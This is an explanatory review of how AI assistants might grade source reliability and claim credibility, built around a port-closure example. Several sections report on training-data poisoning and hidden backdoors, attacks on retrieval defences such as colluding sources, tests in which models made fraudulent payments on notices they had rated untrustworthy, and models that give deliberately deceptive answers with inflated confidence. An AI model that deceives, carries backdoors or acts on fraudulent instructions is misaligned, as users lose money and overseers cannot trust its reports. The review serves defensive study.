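Poisoning a model's training data may take very few documents. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in 2025 that the number of planted documents needed to poison a model stays nearly constant as models and their training sets grow. About 250 documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is very different from teaching them to state a believable falsehood.

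Inspecting training documents one at a time may not reveal poisoning. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude try to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small model misbehave. Claude succeeded after enough attempts, mostly with fiction and role-play. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean, contrasting data to poisoned data that had little effect by itself could create a hidden backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only after a certain cue. Both findings are about behaviour, so they don't establish how poisoned training affects calibration.

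*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) is more relevant to false beliefs, although it doesn't measure calibration either. It tested very small models (3.5 million to 86 million parameters) trained on a mix of correct and false answers. When the false answers all followed one consistent rule, the models preferred the correct answer 43.5% to 48.8% of the time, so they showed no preference for the truth. Larger models trained on far more varied data may be better at detecting conflicts between a false rule and other things they have learned.

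If coherence matters in training as it does in retrieval, a model that has learned a consistent set of false claims should be confident about them and give the same wrong answer every time. Its calibration on other subjects might not change. Researchers could test this by planting consistent false claims about one subject in the training data, asking the model questions without providing documents, and comparing its expected calibration error (ECE) on that subject with its ECE on others.

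### Would a separate source grade have caught these attacks?

A letter for source reliability would have helped in several of these cases, because most of the planted text came from sources with no record:

| Attack | Did the study measure calibration? | Would a source letter have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| False comment on a web page | Yes, with ECE | Yes, if the comment gets its own letter |
| Planted building rules | Yes, with ECE | Yes, if new documents start at F |
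| Planted news | Only within the Brier score | Only if someone verifies the publisher |
| Revised false evidence | No, it measured belief | Probably |
| Small changes to the prompt | No, it measured average confidence | No |
| Poisoned training data | No | Not when the model answers |

The letter for the web comment has to go to whoever made the claim, as with the news pages that copied the anonymous post. If a system gave one letter to each website, a stranger's comment on the port authority's page would get the authority's B.

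In a test of a related attack on the building rules, a filter that removed passages from documents outside an approved list raised the share of correct answers from 42% to 86%, without judging whether any passage was true. A harder case in the same thesis used fabricated notices saying that an amendment had changed a rule. All 18 answers repeated the false value, though some also gave the true one and described it as out of date. One notice said the width of an escape stair had changed from 800 mm to 900 mm. Amendments like this happen, so the claim might reasonably get a 3 for credibility. The government is a reliable source of building rules, but the notice may not have come from the government, so its reliability grade should be an F until someone has checked.

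The same problem limits how much a source-reliability letter can help against planted news. Lu and Zhang put different publishers' names on identical articles, and forecasts moved by 21 points whether the name belonged to a major news agency or an obscure website. A letter based on the name would have been wrong whenever the name was false. Since the choice of name did not affect the forecasts, a letter might not have affected them either.

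The revised evidence in Wan and colleagues' study is the best argument for keeping the two grades apart. The credibility number measures how well a claim fits known facts, and the revisions removed conflicts with those facts, so the claim would have received a better number than it deserved. The reliability letter would have stayed at F as long as it was based on the source's record. If a model chose the letter by judging how trustworthy the text seemed, the revisions would probably have improved that grade too.

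Small changes to a prompt involve no source to grade or claim to check. Poisoned training data leaves no document to grade when the model answers, but a developer could grade sources while collecting the data. An F might justify leaving out a small, unknown website that supplied 250 similar documents. Grading would not have stopped the data in Balcells Obeso and colleagues' test, because Claude wrote it, and a developer would probably give its own model a good grade.

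## Can a system be built to act on source and claim ratings?

Developers have built several systems that use source ratings, and in tests some repeat far fewer planted answers than ordinary retrieval does. But most stop working when false documents outnumber true ones, and few researchers have tested them against attackers who know how they work. Models also often carry out requests based on notices they have just rated untrustworthy.

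### Giving the model a rating

In the simplest design, which *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) calls credibility-aware generation, the model receives each retrieved document with a credibility label and uses both to answer. A model may not use the labels without training, so the researchers trained one on about 15,000 examples. They added labels to whole documents and single sentences in existing question-and-answer data, along with explanations that used the labels to justify the answer. The labels were levels instead of numerical scores, to make them easier for the model to interpret. The retraining by Schuster and colleagues and the instructions tested by Zhang and colleagues had a similar aim, but relied on the model to assess the sources itself.

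Another design changes the model's calculations as it processes the documents. In its simplest version, the system multiplies the attention the model gives each document by that document's rating, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. If a model gives equal attention to the port authority's notice and the anonymous post, ratings of 0.8 and 0.2 change the split from 50:50 to 80:20. This requires access to the model's internals. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) criticises an early method of this kind, CrAM, for taking its ratings from the model's own knowledge. People use retrieval because that knowledge is incomplete; for example, it doesn't include whether a port will close this Friday.

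A system can also apply the rating earlier, when it chooses which documents the model will read. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplies each document's similarity to the question by a weight for its kind of source. Government pages have a weight of 0.90, established news 0.75, blogs 0.50 and user posts 0.40. Suppose the anonymous post has a similarity of 0.9 to the haulier's question and the authority's notice has 0.6. After weighting, the post scores 0.36 and the notice 0.54, so the notice moves into first place.

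One test of such a system used ten questions and 120 health documents, ten of them false. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%, but the share of false documents fell only from 32% to 28%, and it rose for two of the questions. The test is too small to settle much, but it suggests that favouring good sources is easier than keeping out false documents.

All these designs need someone to assign the ratings. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon set their weights by hand for whole categories of sources, so a port authority would start with 0.90 regardless of how many closures it had wrongly denied. They also tried adjusting the weights after each question, but this required knowing which documents were false, and a working system wouldn't have that information.

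New sources are another difficulty. The system gave unknown sources a weight of 0.35, which was lower than the weight for blogs and just above the 0.30 for AI-generated text, so it treated F sources almost like E sources. This protects users against throwaway accounts, but it would also give little weight to the tugboat crews' union's first post. A generous default would be worse, since a source with a bad record could escape it by opening a new account. A separate claim grade helps because a newcomer's corroborated claim can still be rated F1.

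Labels can also be forged. When the researchers gave false documents the labels of better sources, the system had more trouble keeping them out. A rating therefore has to be based on something the system has checked, such as the web address a page came from or a digital signature, and not on the page's own description of its source. Even that won't help if someone hacks a good source's account, a danger Hwang and colleagues acknowledge in their own method.

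### Estimating reliability from agreement

That method avoids hand-set ratings by working out each source's reliability from how often it agrees with the others:

1. The system writes factual questions based on the documents and answers each one from each source separately. If a source has nothing relevant, the answer is "I don't know".
2. All sources start with equal weight. For each question, the system groups answers that mean the same thing and picks the group with the most weight behind it.
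3. A source's estimated reliability, w, is the share of its answers that match the winning ones, ignoring "I don't know".
4. The source's new weight is Nw − 1, where N is the number of sources. The system repeats steps 2 and 3 until the weights settle.

A source that picked at random from N possible answers would be right 1/N of the time, so its weight would be zero. When a user asks a question, the system checks sources from most to least reliable until it finds four with relevant information, then takes a weighted vote. With 1,000 sources, stopping at four cut model calls per question from 1,000 to about nine, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

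A weighted vote can select the correct answer even when more sources support a wrong one. In one example, two sources with estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32 said that a television series returned in November 2018. A third, with an estimated reliability of 0.89, correctly said November 2017. With six sources in all, the formula gives the correct answer a weight of 4.3 and the wrong one a weight of 1.5.

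Hwang and colleagues also checked claims by two politicians and an X account against Google News results to estimate how often each source's claims were true. The estimates were 18%, 54% and 66%, compared with 17%, 61% and 74% from human fact-checking. These are close, but famous politicians get plenty of news coverage. The researchers expect the method to struggle with specialised topics, where there is less to check a claim against.

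Agreement is a poor guide to reliability when sources collude. Suppose the freight speculator runs three of five sources. All five agree on eight of ten test questions, and the speculator's three tell the same lie about the other two, winning both votes by three to two. The speculator's sources now have an estimated reliability of 100% and a weight of 4 each, while the honest ones have 80% and a weight of 3, so the next lie will win by 12 to 6.

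In one of Hwang and colleagues' tests, up to seven of nine sources were adversaries that told the truth only 10% of the time. Hwang and colleagues' method still performed well, while an unweighted vote did much worse once there were more than four adversaries. The good result probably depended on the adversaries contradicting each other. Seven sources that always told the same lie would have outvoted two honest ones from the start, and a single controller would make sure that their lies matched.

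### Answering from each document separately

One planted page can mislead a model that reads all its documents together. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, prevented this with a system called RobustRAG. The model answers the question from each document separately, and the system combines the answers.

For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a vote across the pages it retrieves, which can guarantee that planted pages don't change the result. Suppose it retrieves ten pages and an attacker has planted one. If the nine honest pages split six to three, the planted page can only make it six to four. The attacker can't change the winning answer if that answer's lead among the honest pages is larger than the number of planted pages. This holds whatever the planted pages contain and however much the attacker knows about the system.

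Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG therefore collects the keywords from each separate answer, keeps the ones that appear in enough answers, and has the model write a final answer from those keywords alone. With ten answers, a keyword has to appear in at least two, so a single planted page can't introduce a new word.

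When one of ten pages was planted, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer to 71% of multiple-choice questions about recent news, and to 38% when the answers were free text. When five of the ten were planted, they could guarantee none. They calculated these figures over a set of questions, using clean pages and known answers, so a user can't use them to determine whether a particular answer is safe.

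*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that also uses a source rating. The system again answers from each document separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, and the model writes its final answer from that set. If two sets are equally large, the system picks the one with the higher-ranked search results.

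If the second model never makes a mistake and fewer than half the documents are malicious, the largest set contains all the honest documents and nothing else. With a fallible checker, the proof allows at most a fifth of the documents to be malicious, and the chance of excluding them all approaches 100% only as the number of documents grows. For the usual ten documents, test results are a better guide. These are the shares of correct answers from a small Llama model when one document contained hidden instructions:

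| System | No attack | Attack in the top result | Attack in the tenth result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 64% | 48% | 13% |
| RobustRAG | 65% | 61% | 60% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 70% | 66% | 68% |

The newer system was also much better at long answers, where reducing everything to keywords loses a lot. But its use of search rank as a source rating is debatable. Xiang and colleagues had refused to use rank because attackers can manipulate it. Shen and colleagues, who include three of the same people, argue that search engine companies have spent two decades learning to resist manipulation. Rank is probably better than no rating, but it also reflects how well a page matches the question, so it isn't really a record of the source's accuracy.

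Rank matters only in a tie, so it wouldn't help the assistant in the port example. The three news pages, all copies of one anonymous post, agree with each other and contradict the authority's notice. They form the largest consistent set, so the system would keep them and discard the notice, even if the notice were the first search result.

Honest pages can cause a similar failure. If nine pages give the port's normal timetable and only the union's page mentions Friday's strike, the system discards the one page that is up to date. The guarantee protects the majority's answer, even though that answer may be outdated.

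A system could record a disagreement instead of deleting the losing side. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) compares each claim in an answer with each document separately and labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant. On 2,293 test cases, Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash was right 93% of the time about whether the documents conflicted. The union's page would stay on file as a contradiction that someone should look into, though the labels don't show who is right.

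### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker knows how a defence works and designs the attack to get past it. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a layered defence that did considerably worse against such an attacker than against fixed attacks, even though the attacker made only minimal changes. Good results against fixed attacks are therefore weak evidence that a defence will keep working once attackers adapt to it.

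RobustRAG's guarantee covers adaptive attackers only if they plant no more than a few pages, so an attacker's obvious response is to plant more. *ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting up to five documents per question in systems that retrieved five at a time. The planted documents came from a mix of three attack methods and all supported the same false answer.

Their own system, ShieldRAG, starts by dropping documents that share too few words with the question, or suspiciously many. It answers from each remaining document separately, then uses each candidate answer to write a new search query. The second search excludes the documents that produced the candidates. The model removes conflicting and unsupported claims from what it finds, adds what it already knows about the subject, and writes the final answer. These are the shares of correct answers on 100 general-knowledge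 questions, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| System | No planted documents | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 79% | 61% | 47% | 30% |
| RobustRAG | 56% | 50% | 39% | 29% |
| ShieldRAG | 87% | 84% | 85% | 77% |

With five planted documents, RobustRAG did no better than a system with no defence, while ShieldRAG still answered 77% correctly. However, the same model answered 81% correctly with no documents, so by that point the documents were slightly lowering ShieldRAG's accuracy. The model's memory probably explains much of ShieldRAG's resistance, and memory wouldn't help with questions about upcoming events.

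Wei and colleagues also tried an attacker who knew the limits of the word filter and had GPT-4o rewrite the planted documents to fit within them. After up to ten rewrites per question, accuracy on a harder set of questions fell from 56% to 51%, and the share of answers that repeated the lie rose from 20% to 27%. The loss was modest, but this attacker targeted only the first filter, and one who also planted documents supporting the false answer in the second search might do better.

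He found that attackers who tailored false building rules to a layered defence did no better than those who didn't. This is only slightly reassuring, because one of the three tailored attacks could produce false passages for only 32 of the 72 targets, and only one of the three was designed to beat the single layer tested in a follow-up.

A defence can also introduce errors. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared a small Llama model's answers to the same 100 questions with and without a defence called TrustRAG, which removes groups of very similar documents and checks the rest against the model's own knowledge. With one planted passage per question, a text search for the attacker's answer suggested that TrustRAG had prevented 20 false answers and introduced 20 new ones. When the researchers read the responses, they found that it had prevented 16 and introduced six,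 so it still helped overall. The other 14 apparent new errors mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it.

Simply telling the model to be careful about unreliable evidence raised the share of answers endorsing the planted claim from 35% to 61% on these questions. Dahal and Xiong also tested a detector that looks for unusual retrieval scores. It caught 59 of 60 answers containing the attacker's claim when one passage was planted, but none when five were planted, because every passage then came from the attacker and none looked unusual.

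### Acting on notices the model distrusts

An assistant that can make payments or change a calendar has to choose actions as well as answers. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models' credibility ratings affected what the models did. They wrote 196 false notices and paired each with a genuine one from the same fictional organisation. Of the false notices, 79 asked for money or login details, and 117 concerned logistics such as a changed schedule or location.

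Each model first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. The user then asked it, in the same conversation, to do what the notice required with simulated tools. The researchers counted an action as harmful if the model issued a complete command containing the harmful details, such as a payment to the fraudster. They also ran the test without the rating step, and with a short warning that messages about urgent deadlines, account verification or fees are often fraudulent.

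| Model | Harmful, no rating step | Harmful, rating first | Harmful when rated 1–3 | Harmful, rating and warning | Legitimate, rating first | Legitimate, rating and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 75% | 63% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91% | 83% | 73% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 97% | 72% | 67% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
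| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 48% | 29% | 27% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

The models acted on 27% to 99% of the false notices they had rated 3 or lower. Gemini-3.6-Flash was the most careful and refused every request for money or login details. But it carried out 48% of the logistics requests, having rated those notices 1.7 on average. The kind of action requested seems to have influenced it more than the rating did.

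The user's instruction mattered a great deal. In another version, the user forwarded the notice with the necessary details and asked the model to handle it as it thought best. Harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level, and among notices rated 3 or lower they fell from 67% to 27%. Legitimate actions fell by a similar proportion. The user may know something the assistant doesn't, so obeying isn't always a mistake. Kanaan and colleagues also didn't separate actions that came with a warning to the user from those that didn't. Still, an assistant shouldn't enter someone's bank code on a website it considers untrustworthy just because they asked.

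When the researchers added spelling mistakes and other signs of a scam, the average rating fell by almost a whole point, but harmful actions fell by only 4.8 percentage points. A developer could therefore make a model much better at recognising bad sources without making it much safer.

Without the rating step, harmful actions rose by 15 points on average, and by 27 points for requests involving money or login details. This is a reason to make an assistant grade a notice before it acts, even if nobody reads the grade. A developer who tests an assistant with the rating step and then removes it to save time will overestimate the assistant's safety.

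### The cost of general distrust

The warning reduced Gemini-3.6-Flash's harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but it also cut the legitimate tasks it completed from 89% to 48%. If 10 of every 1,000 notices were false, the warning would prevent about two harmful actions and block about 400 legitimate ones, or roughly 185 for each harmful action prevented. That might be worthwhile for large bank transfers but not for calendar entries. The genuine notices in the study resembled scams, so the warning would probably block a smaller share of legitimate actions for ordinary messages. The tradeoff was much better for Gemma-2-27B, whose rate of harmful actions fell by 20 points while its rate of legitimate ones fell by 7.

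Training can make a model more selective than a warning does. Kanaan and colleagues trained two models to refuse 249 false notices and act on 249 genuine ones, then tested them on 204 attacks adapted from scam texts and fact-checked claims. With the rating step, Llama's harmful actions fell from 78% to 27%, and it still completed 97% of legitimate tasks. Gemma-2-9B's harmful actions fell from 87% to 16%, but its completion of legitimate tasks fell from 98% to 84%. Without the rating step, the protection was weaker and, for Llama, varied a lot between training runs. Training on genuine notices alone made both models more willing to carry out harmful requests, a risk for any developer who trains an assistant only on examples of helpfulness. The researchers didn't test attackers who adapted to the training.

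In *An Educational and Validation Tool for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Janku, Xiao and Caris describe VeraCTI, which checks reports of computer attacks on the principle that "all information is false until proven". It comes close to using both Admiralty grades, since it looks up the source's reputation and searches separately for outside evidence about the claim. It then combines these results with other signs into a single probability that the report is misleading, and lists its reasons. In a test on 150 reports, it detected complete fabrications well but was only moderately successful with genuine reports that had been partly altered. VeraCTI also treats an indicator missing from outside databases as a possible inconsistency, which pushes the claim from a 6 (truth cannot be judged) towards a 5 (improbable), even though a new attack may be missing because nobody else has reported it yet.

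Kanaan and colleagues instead suggest that a model's uncertainty should trigger verification or restraint before it takes any consequential action. A developer could enforce this outside the model, with software that holds any payment based on an ungraded source until someone has confirmed it by another route. The model's tendency to obey the user would then matter less, and if an F6 notice was genuine, the haulier would have to deal with a phone call instead of a refusal.

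## What should an AI system's answer say about its sources and its claims?

After weighing its sources, an assistant has to decide how much of that work to show the haulier. It could give only a probability, only the Admiralty grades, or a probability and a separate assessment of how good the evidence is. It could also give a probability, list the sources behind it, and say how the figure would change if one of them were false.

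### Four ways to answer the haulier

All four answers use the same evidence. The port opens on about 95% of Fridays, so the odds of a closure start at 1 to 19. Suppose anonymous posts like this one are five times as common before a real closure as before an ordinary Friday. Suppose also that the authority denies such rumours 90% of the time when the port is going to open and 60% of the time when it is going to close, because it sometimes wants to keep ships coming until the last moment. The denial then multiplies the odds of a closure by 0.6/0.9, or two-thirds. The three news pages copied the post, so they change nothing:

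odds of closure = 1/19 × 5 × 2/3 = 0.175

This is a 15% chance of a closure, or an 85% chance that the port opens.

| Kind of answer | What the haulier reads |
|---|---|
| Single probability | The port is 85% likely to open on Friday. |
| Admiralty grades | Port authority's notice that the port will open: B2. Anonymous post that it will close, repeated by three news sites: F4. |
| Probability and basis | The port is 85% likely to open on Friday. The evidence is thin: one anonymous post, and a denial from an authority that wrongly denied a closure last year. |
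| What-if answer | The port is 85% likely to open on Friday. This rests on its usual Friday opening, the authority's denial, and one anonymous post that three news sites copied. If the post is a hoax, the figure is 97%. If the authority would deny a closure either way, it is 79%. A strike notice from the tug crews' union would cut it to about 22%. |

Suppose a trip to a closed port costs the haulier £600, and staying at home when the port is open costs £200. Sending the truck is worthwhile if the chance that the port is open is above 75%. The haulier needs only that probability to make the decision, which is the main argument for Samet's proposal to report one number. But the haulier can't tell from it whether a phone call might change the decision.

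The Admiralty grades show that two sources disagree and that only one has a track record. They don't give the haulier a probability to compare with 75%, and they leave out how often the port opens on Fridays. If the assistant had listed the news pages separately without saying they were copies, the haulier would have seen four reports of a closure against one denial.

From a statement of the basis, the haulier learns that the evidence is thin and why. The statement doesn't indicate how far new evidence might move the estimate, or in which direction. It could also lead the haulier to discount for the thin evidence a second time and keep the truck at home.

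The haulier can use the what-if answer to work out which source is worth checking. Exposing the post as a hoax would raise the estimate, and discounting the authority's denial would lower it only to 79%, so neither would change the decision. A strike notice would change it by lowering the estimate to 22%, assuming that such a notice is 20 times as likely before a real closure as before an ordinary Friday. The haulier should therefore ring the union and needn't spend the morning investigating the anonymous account.

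"If the post is a hoax" must mean that the post no longer counts as evidence, not that the port will definitely open, because a fake post can still turn out to be right. Removing one source at a time can also hide a deception. If a speculator had planted three stories that the assistant took for independent reports, removing any one of them would leave the other two, and the answer would seem better supported than it was. The assistant should therefore also work out how its answer would change if all the sources that might share an owner were fake.

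### What intelligence agencies already require

US intelligence agencies require something close to the what-if answer from their analysts. The rules are in ICD 203, the directive that also contains the American table of probability words. According to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*, an official web page, the standards date from 2007 and the Director of National Intelligence last approved them in June 2023. Analysts have to meet nine standards of tradecraft, meaning professional method, and each can be applied to the port:

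| What the analyst must do | What it would mean in the port answer |
|---|---|
| Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods | The post is anonymous, and the authority has a reason to deny a closure |
| Express and explain uncertainty | 85%, and why it isn't higher |
| Separate information from assumptions and judgments | The denial is information; the idea that the authority might be hiding a closure is an assumption |
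| Analyse alternatives | The post could be a real leak, a mistake or a hoax |
| Show relevance and implications | What a closure would mean for the delivery |
| Argue clearly and logically | The main answer comes first |
| Explain any change from earlier judgments | The figure was 95% before the post appeared |
| Make accurate judgments | The assistant gives a figure even though the question is hard |
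| Use visual information where it helps | Probably nothing here |

The first and third standards matter most when someone may be lying. ODNI lists "possible denial and deception" among the things an analyst may need to say about a source, along with the source's access, motives and biases. Analysts should also state any assumption their argument depends on, explain what follows if it is wrong, and identify signs that would change their judgment.

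Under a companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, analysts should cite the most original source that presents the information in usable form. In the port case that is the anonymous post, and an assistant that cited the regional newspaper instead would make the claim look better supported than it is. Analysts must also keep a record of sources that may change or disappear, such as web pages, normally for at least a year. ODNI strongly encourages a short summary of the sources as a whole, covering their strengths and weaknesses, which ones matter most to the key judgments, and which corroborate or contradict each other.

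Under both directives, analysts describe each source in a few words and don't have to give it a letter and a number. An AI developer could therefore adopt American sourcing rules without the Admiralty Code.

In January 2025 the agencies extended these rules to AI. Under ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they must, where relevant, design AI systems so that staff can follow both directives. Data must be traceable from a system's inputs to its outputs, as far as practicable. Staff must be able to challenge and reject an AI system's findings, and they remain accountable for the resulting analysis. Anyone who receives data that AI produced or substantially influenced should normally be told so, for example by a watermark. Most of the directive doesn't apply to free public tools that staff use on the same terms as everyone else.

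A separate standard, signed in December 2024, sets out how analysts should cite public and commercial data. Federal News Network reports that it covers commercial services powered by AI, and MeriTalk reports that it covers generative AI tools. Some of these rules may change, because an undated notice on ODNI's *Policies* page announces a review of intelligence policies for compliance with "Executive direction".

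The AI directive doesn't specify what an AI system's answer should contain. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) does so for two of the nine standards, the ones on separating information from judgment and on alternatives. McMahon, a US government analyst, wrote the paper at Harvard's Belfer Center. An AI tool would have to cite its source documents so that an analyst could retrace its findings, and mark which words came directly from them. It would also have to report facts without interpreting them. In McMahon's example, a surveillance report says that a suspected spy ran red lights and drove the wrong way down a one-way street. The tool should list those actions first. If it then suggests that the driver was trying to evade surveillance, it should cite a source that explains what evasive driving looks like. If a later report shows that somebody else was driving,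 the tool should revise its conclusion.

McMahon also wants ICD 203 amended to require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their independent judgment and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. He cites studies in which office workers let an AI tool's judgment replace their own. The proposed safeguard depends on an analyst reviewing the AI's output before a decision is made. The haulier has no analyst, so the assistant's answer has to contain enough of the reasoning for a layperson to question it.

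These requirements are reasonable, but McMahon proposes them without testing whether any tool meets them. A US Air Force intelligence unit has proposed the same problem as a research topic. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* discusses how to verify that a language model's summaries are objective, politically independent and traceable to their sources. It notes that the same input can produce different outputs and that a model may cite a source that does not exist.

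### Can people tell whether an answer meets the standards?

Decision scientists raise the more basic objection that people may not agree on whether a report meets the standards. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, ran what they describe as the first empirical test of ICD 203. They gave 41 postgraduate students 27 reports on reasoning problems and a slightly simplified version of the scale that official reviewers use. Three students rated each report as poor, fair, good or excellent on most of the eight criteria. The researchers left out the standard on explaining changes because these reports had no predecessors.

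In a second experiment, 36 other students first spent 45 minutes in groups of two or three agreeing on ratings for a practice report. The researchers measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when their ratings of the same report differ as much as ratings of different reports. They also compared the students' scores with those of experts who knew the problems well.

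| Measure, counting all criteria equally | No practice | 45 minutes of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.29 (poor) | 0.61 (good) |
| Correlation with the experts' scores | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Average gap between two raters, out of 24 points | 5.4 | 4.1 |

Marcoci and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because official reviewers have far more training than these students and discuss their ratings with each other. But the improvement is uncertain, because the 0.61 figure comes from ten reports and its 95% confidence interval runs from below zero to 0.89. Students who had practised together also rated the same report afterwards, so some of their agreement may reflect habits their small group had just formed. The closer match with the experts is better evidence that practice helped, since a group's private habits wouldn't produce it.

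The practice session helped the students agree more about how well a report expressed uncertainty and considered alternatives, but they still disagreed substantially about how well it described its sources, whether its judgments were accurate and whether its logic was clear. Describing sources is the standard that matters most when some sources may be planted. Practice made almost no difference to the reliability of a single rater, and Marcoci and colleagues conclude that no analyst should produce these assessments alone.

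Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that reports meeting the standards are more often right. Marcoci and colleagues left that question for later work. They quote the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who called the assumption that good process produces accuracy a "massive institutional bet". One reason to doubt that assumption is that training in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses didn't improve the British analysts' probability estimates. Marcoci and colleagues also cite a review of 12 structured techniques that US analysts learn. Researchers had tested only six, and only one had worked consistently in credible experiments.

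A developer who pays people to score an assistant's answers against ICD 203 would face the same problems. Several trained raters would have to score each answer, and an answer might score well because it looks professional. Recent evaluations suggest this risk is real. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) tests whether models can draft reports on computer attacks, and scores the drafts partly on criteria from human experts. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an evaluation of triage, deep search and report drafting in which models could produce structured drafts, but none wrote reports that analysts would accept on complex questions such as who was behind an attack. The survey criticizes most research for treating drafting a report and producing verified intelligence as the same thing.

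An advantage of the what-if answer is that a developer can test it without asking anyone's opinion. If the assistant says that the chance of opening would be 97% without the post, the developer can delete the post and its copies from the search results and ask again. An answer of 86% would show that the explanation didn't describe how the assistant reached its figure. Since identical inputs can give different outputs, the developer would have to run the test several times and compare averages. This would partly answer the Air Force's question about traceability, but it wouldn't show that 97% is the right figure, which would require a record of outcomes.

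### Grading the model as a source

The haulier may also want to know how far to trust the assistant. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, considered this for Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. They propose that analysts reduce technical measures, such as a model's error rates and the origin of its training data, to two ratings, one for the model's accuracy and one for its historic consistency, and combine these into a single rating of "statistical confidence". That rating would help the analyst choose a probability term and a confidence statement for the final report, so the official reading it wouldn't have to interpret the model's error rates.

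Hughes and colleagues also ran an exercise in which 16 senior British officials made decisions about election security based on invented outputs from an AI classifier. The officials examined the AI's findings much more closely than they would usually examine other intelligence. They were willing to open an investigation based on the findings but not to take high-stakes action without confirmation from sources that people could interpret. Several wanted a formal scheme for approving models, partly because a model built for one narrow purpose may have no track record.

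Under the Admiralty Code, a model like that is rated F. Giving it a better letter requires many answers with known outcomes. If a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, its true accuracy on such questions could easily be from about 83% to 95%, a range that probably covers more than one letter. Testing 20 subjects this precisely would take 2,000 questions, and a new version of the model would need new tests. Even an unchanged model can become less accurate as the world changes from what its training data describes. Hughes and colleagues cite a study that found such a decline in 91% of cases.

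A single letter would also hide large differences between tasks, since a model might be excellent at arithmetic and poor at local news. Nor does a model's performance on honest pages reliably predict its performance on pages with planted material. False comments on web pages often misled Jev 1.13, but a tester who had only seen it on clean pages might have given it an A. A useful record would cover one version of a model, one subject and one kind of input, and would include tests with planted material. The AI directive would help agencies collect such records, because ODNI requires a central register of models and regular tests for unexpected changes in performance.

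The record should also distinguish between whether the assistant reported a source accurately and whether the claim is true. An assistant that always quotes web pages correctly may still be passing on a claim from an F source, as the regional newspaper did. Agreement between two assistants that read the same post doesn't corroborate the claim.

### When the model is the deceiver

A good record does little to protect readers from a source that lies deliberately, and a language model can be such a source. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked three open models how likely each of their own answers was to be true ("belief") and how firmly they could defend it if challenged ("commitment"). An honest speaker's belief and commitment usually go together.

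Commitment exceeded belief when the models were deceptive. When the researchers told Qwen3-32B to give a false answer that seemed honest, its average belief in its deceptive answers on one set of questions was 7%, but its commitment was 44%. When they also told it to report the highest confidence it could justify, commitment rose to 85% and belief fell to 5%. The gap was smaller when the situation gave Qwen3-32B and a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, a reason to lie but nobody had asked them to. In those deceptive answers, commitment was higher than belief on average, while in the other answers it was the same or lower.

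This matters for any answer that gives a single expression of certainty, because the reader can't tell which of the two it measures. Readers also seem to respond to the wrong one. When people compared two deceptive answers to the same question, in 78% of cases they said they would be more likely to follow the one with the higher commitment score. They hadn't seen the scores, so something in the writing must have influenced them, although it may not have been the commitment itself.

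A developer can use the gap by asking a model separately whether its answer is true. For Qwen3-32B, ranking answers by low belief picked out the deceptive ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.88 on one set of questions and 0.86 on another, compared with 0.73 and 0.72 for low commitment. The developer can also ask a fresh copy of the model that hasn't seen the original instructions. Deceptive answers that nobody had requested still averaged belief scores of 16% to 56% this way, compared with 77% to 81% for other answers. Part of this success may come from detecting false answers in general, since correct answers rarely counted as deceptive.

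The method failed on some models that other researchers had trained to answer wrongly after a trigger, such as a woman's name in the question. Two of these models reported average beliefs of 84% and 87% in their false answers, about as high as for correct ones. Asad and colleagues point out that these models behave as though they believe what the training taught them. A model trained on poisoned data could behave the same way. Asking it whether it is sure would then be useless, and someone would have to check its answers against outside evidence.

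### What could go wrong

The figure of 85% is too exact, because it depends on a guess that posts like this are five times as common before a real closure. If the true ratio is 2, the chance that the port opens is 93%, and if it is 10, the chance is 74%, just below the haulier's threshold. The what-if answer makes this worse by giving several exact figures that depend on the same guess. A range of about 75% to 95% would better reflect this uncertainty and show the haulier that the decision is closer than 85% suggests.

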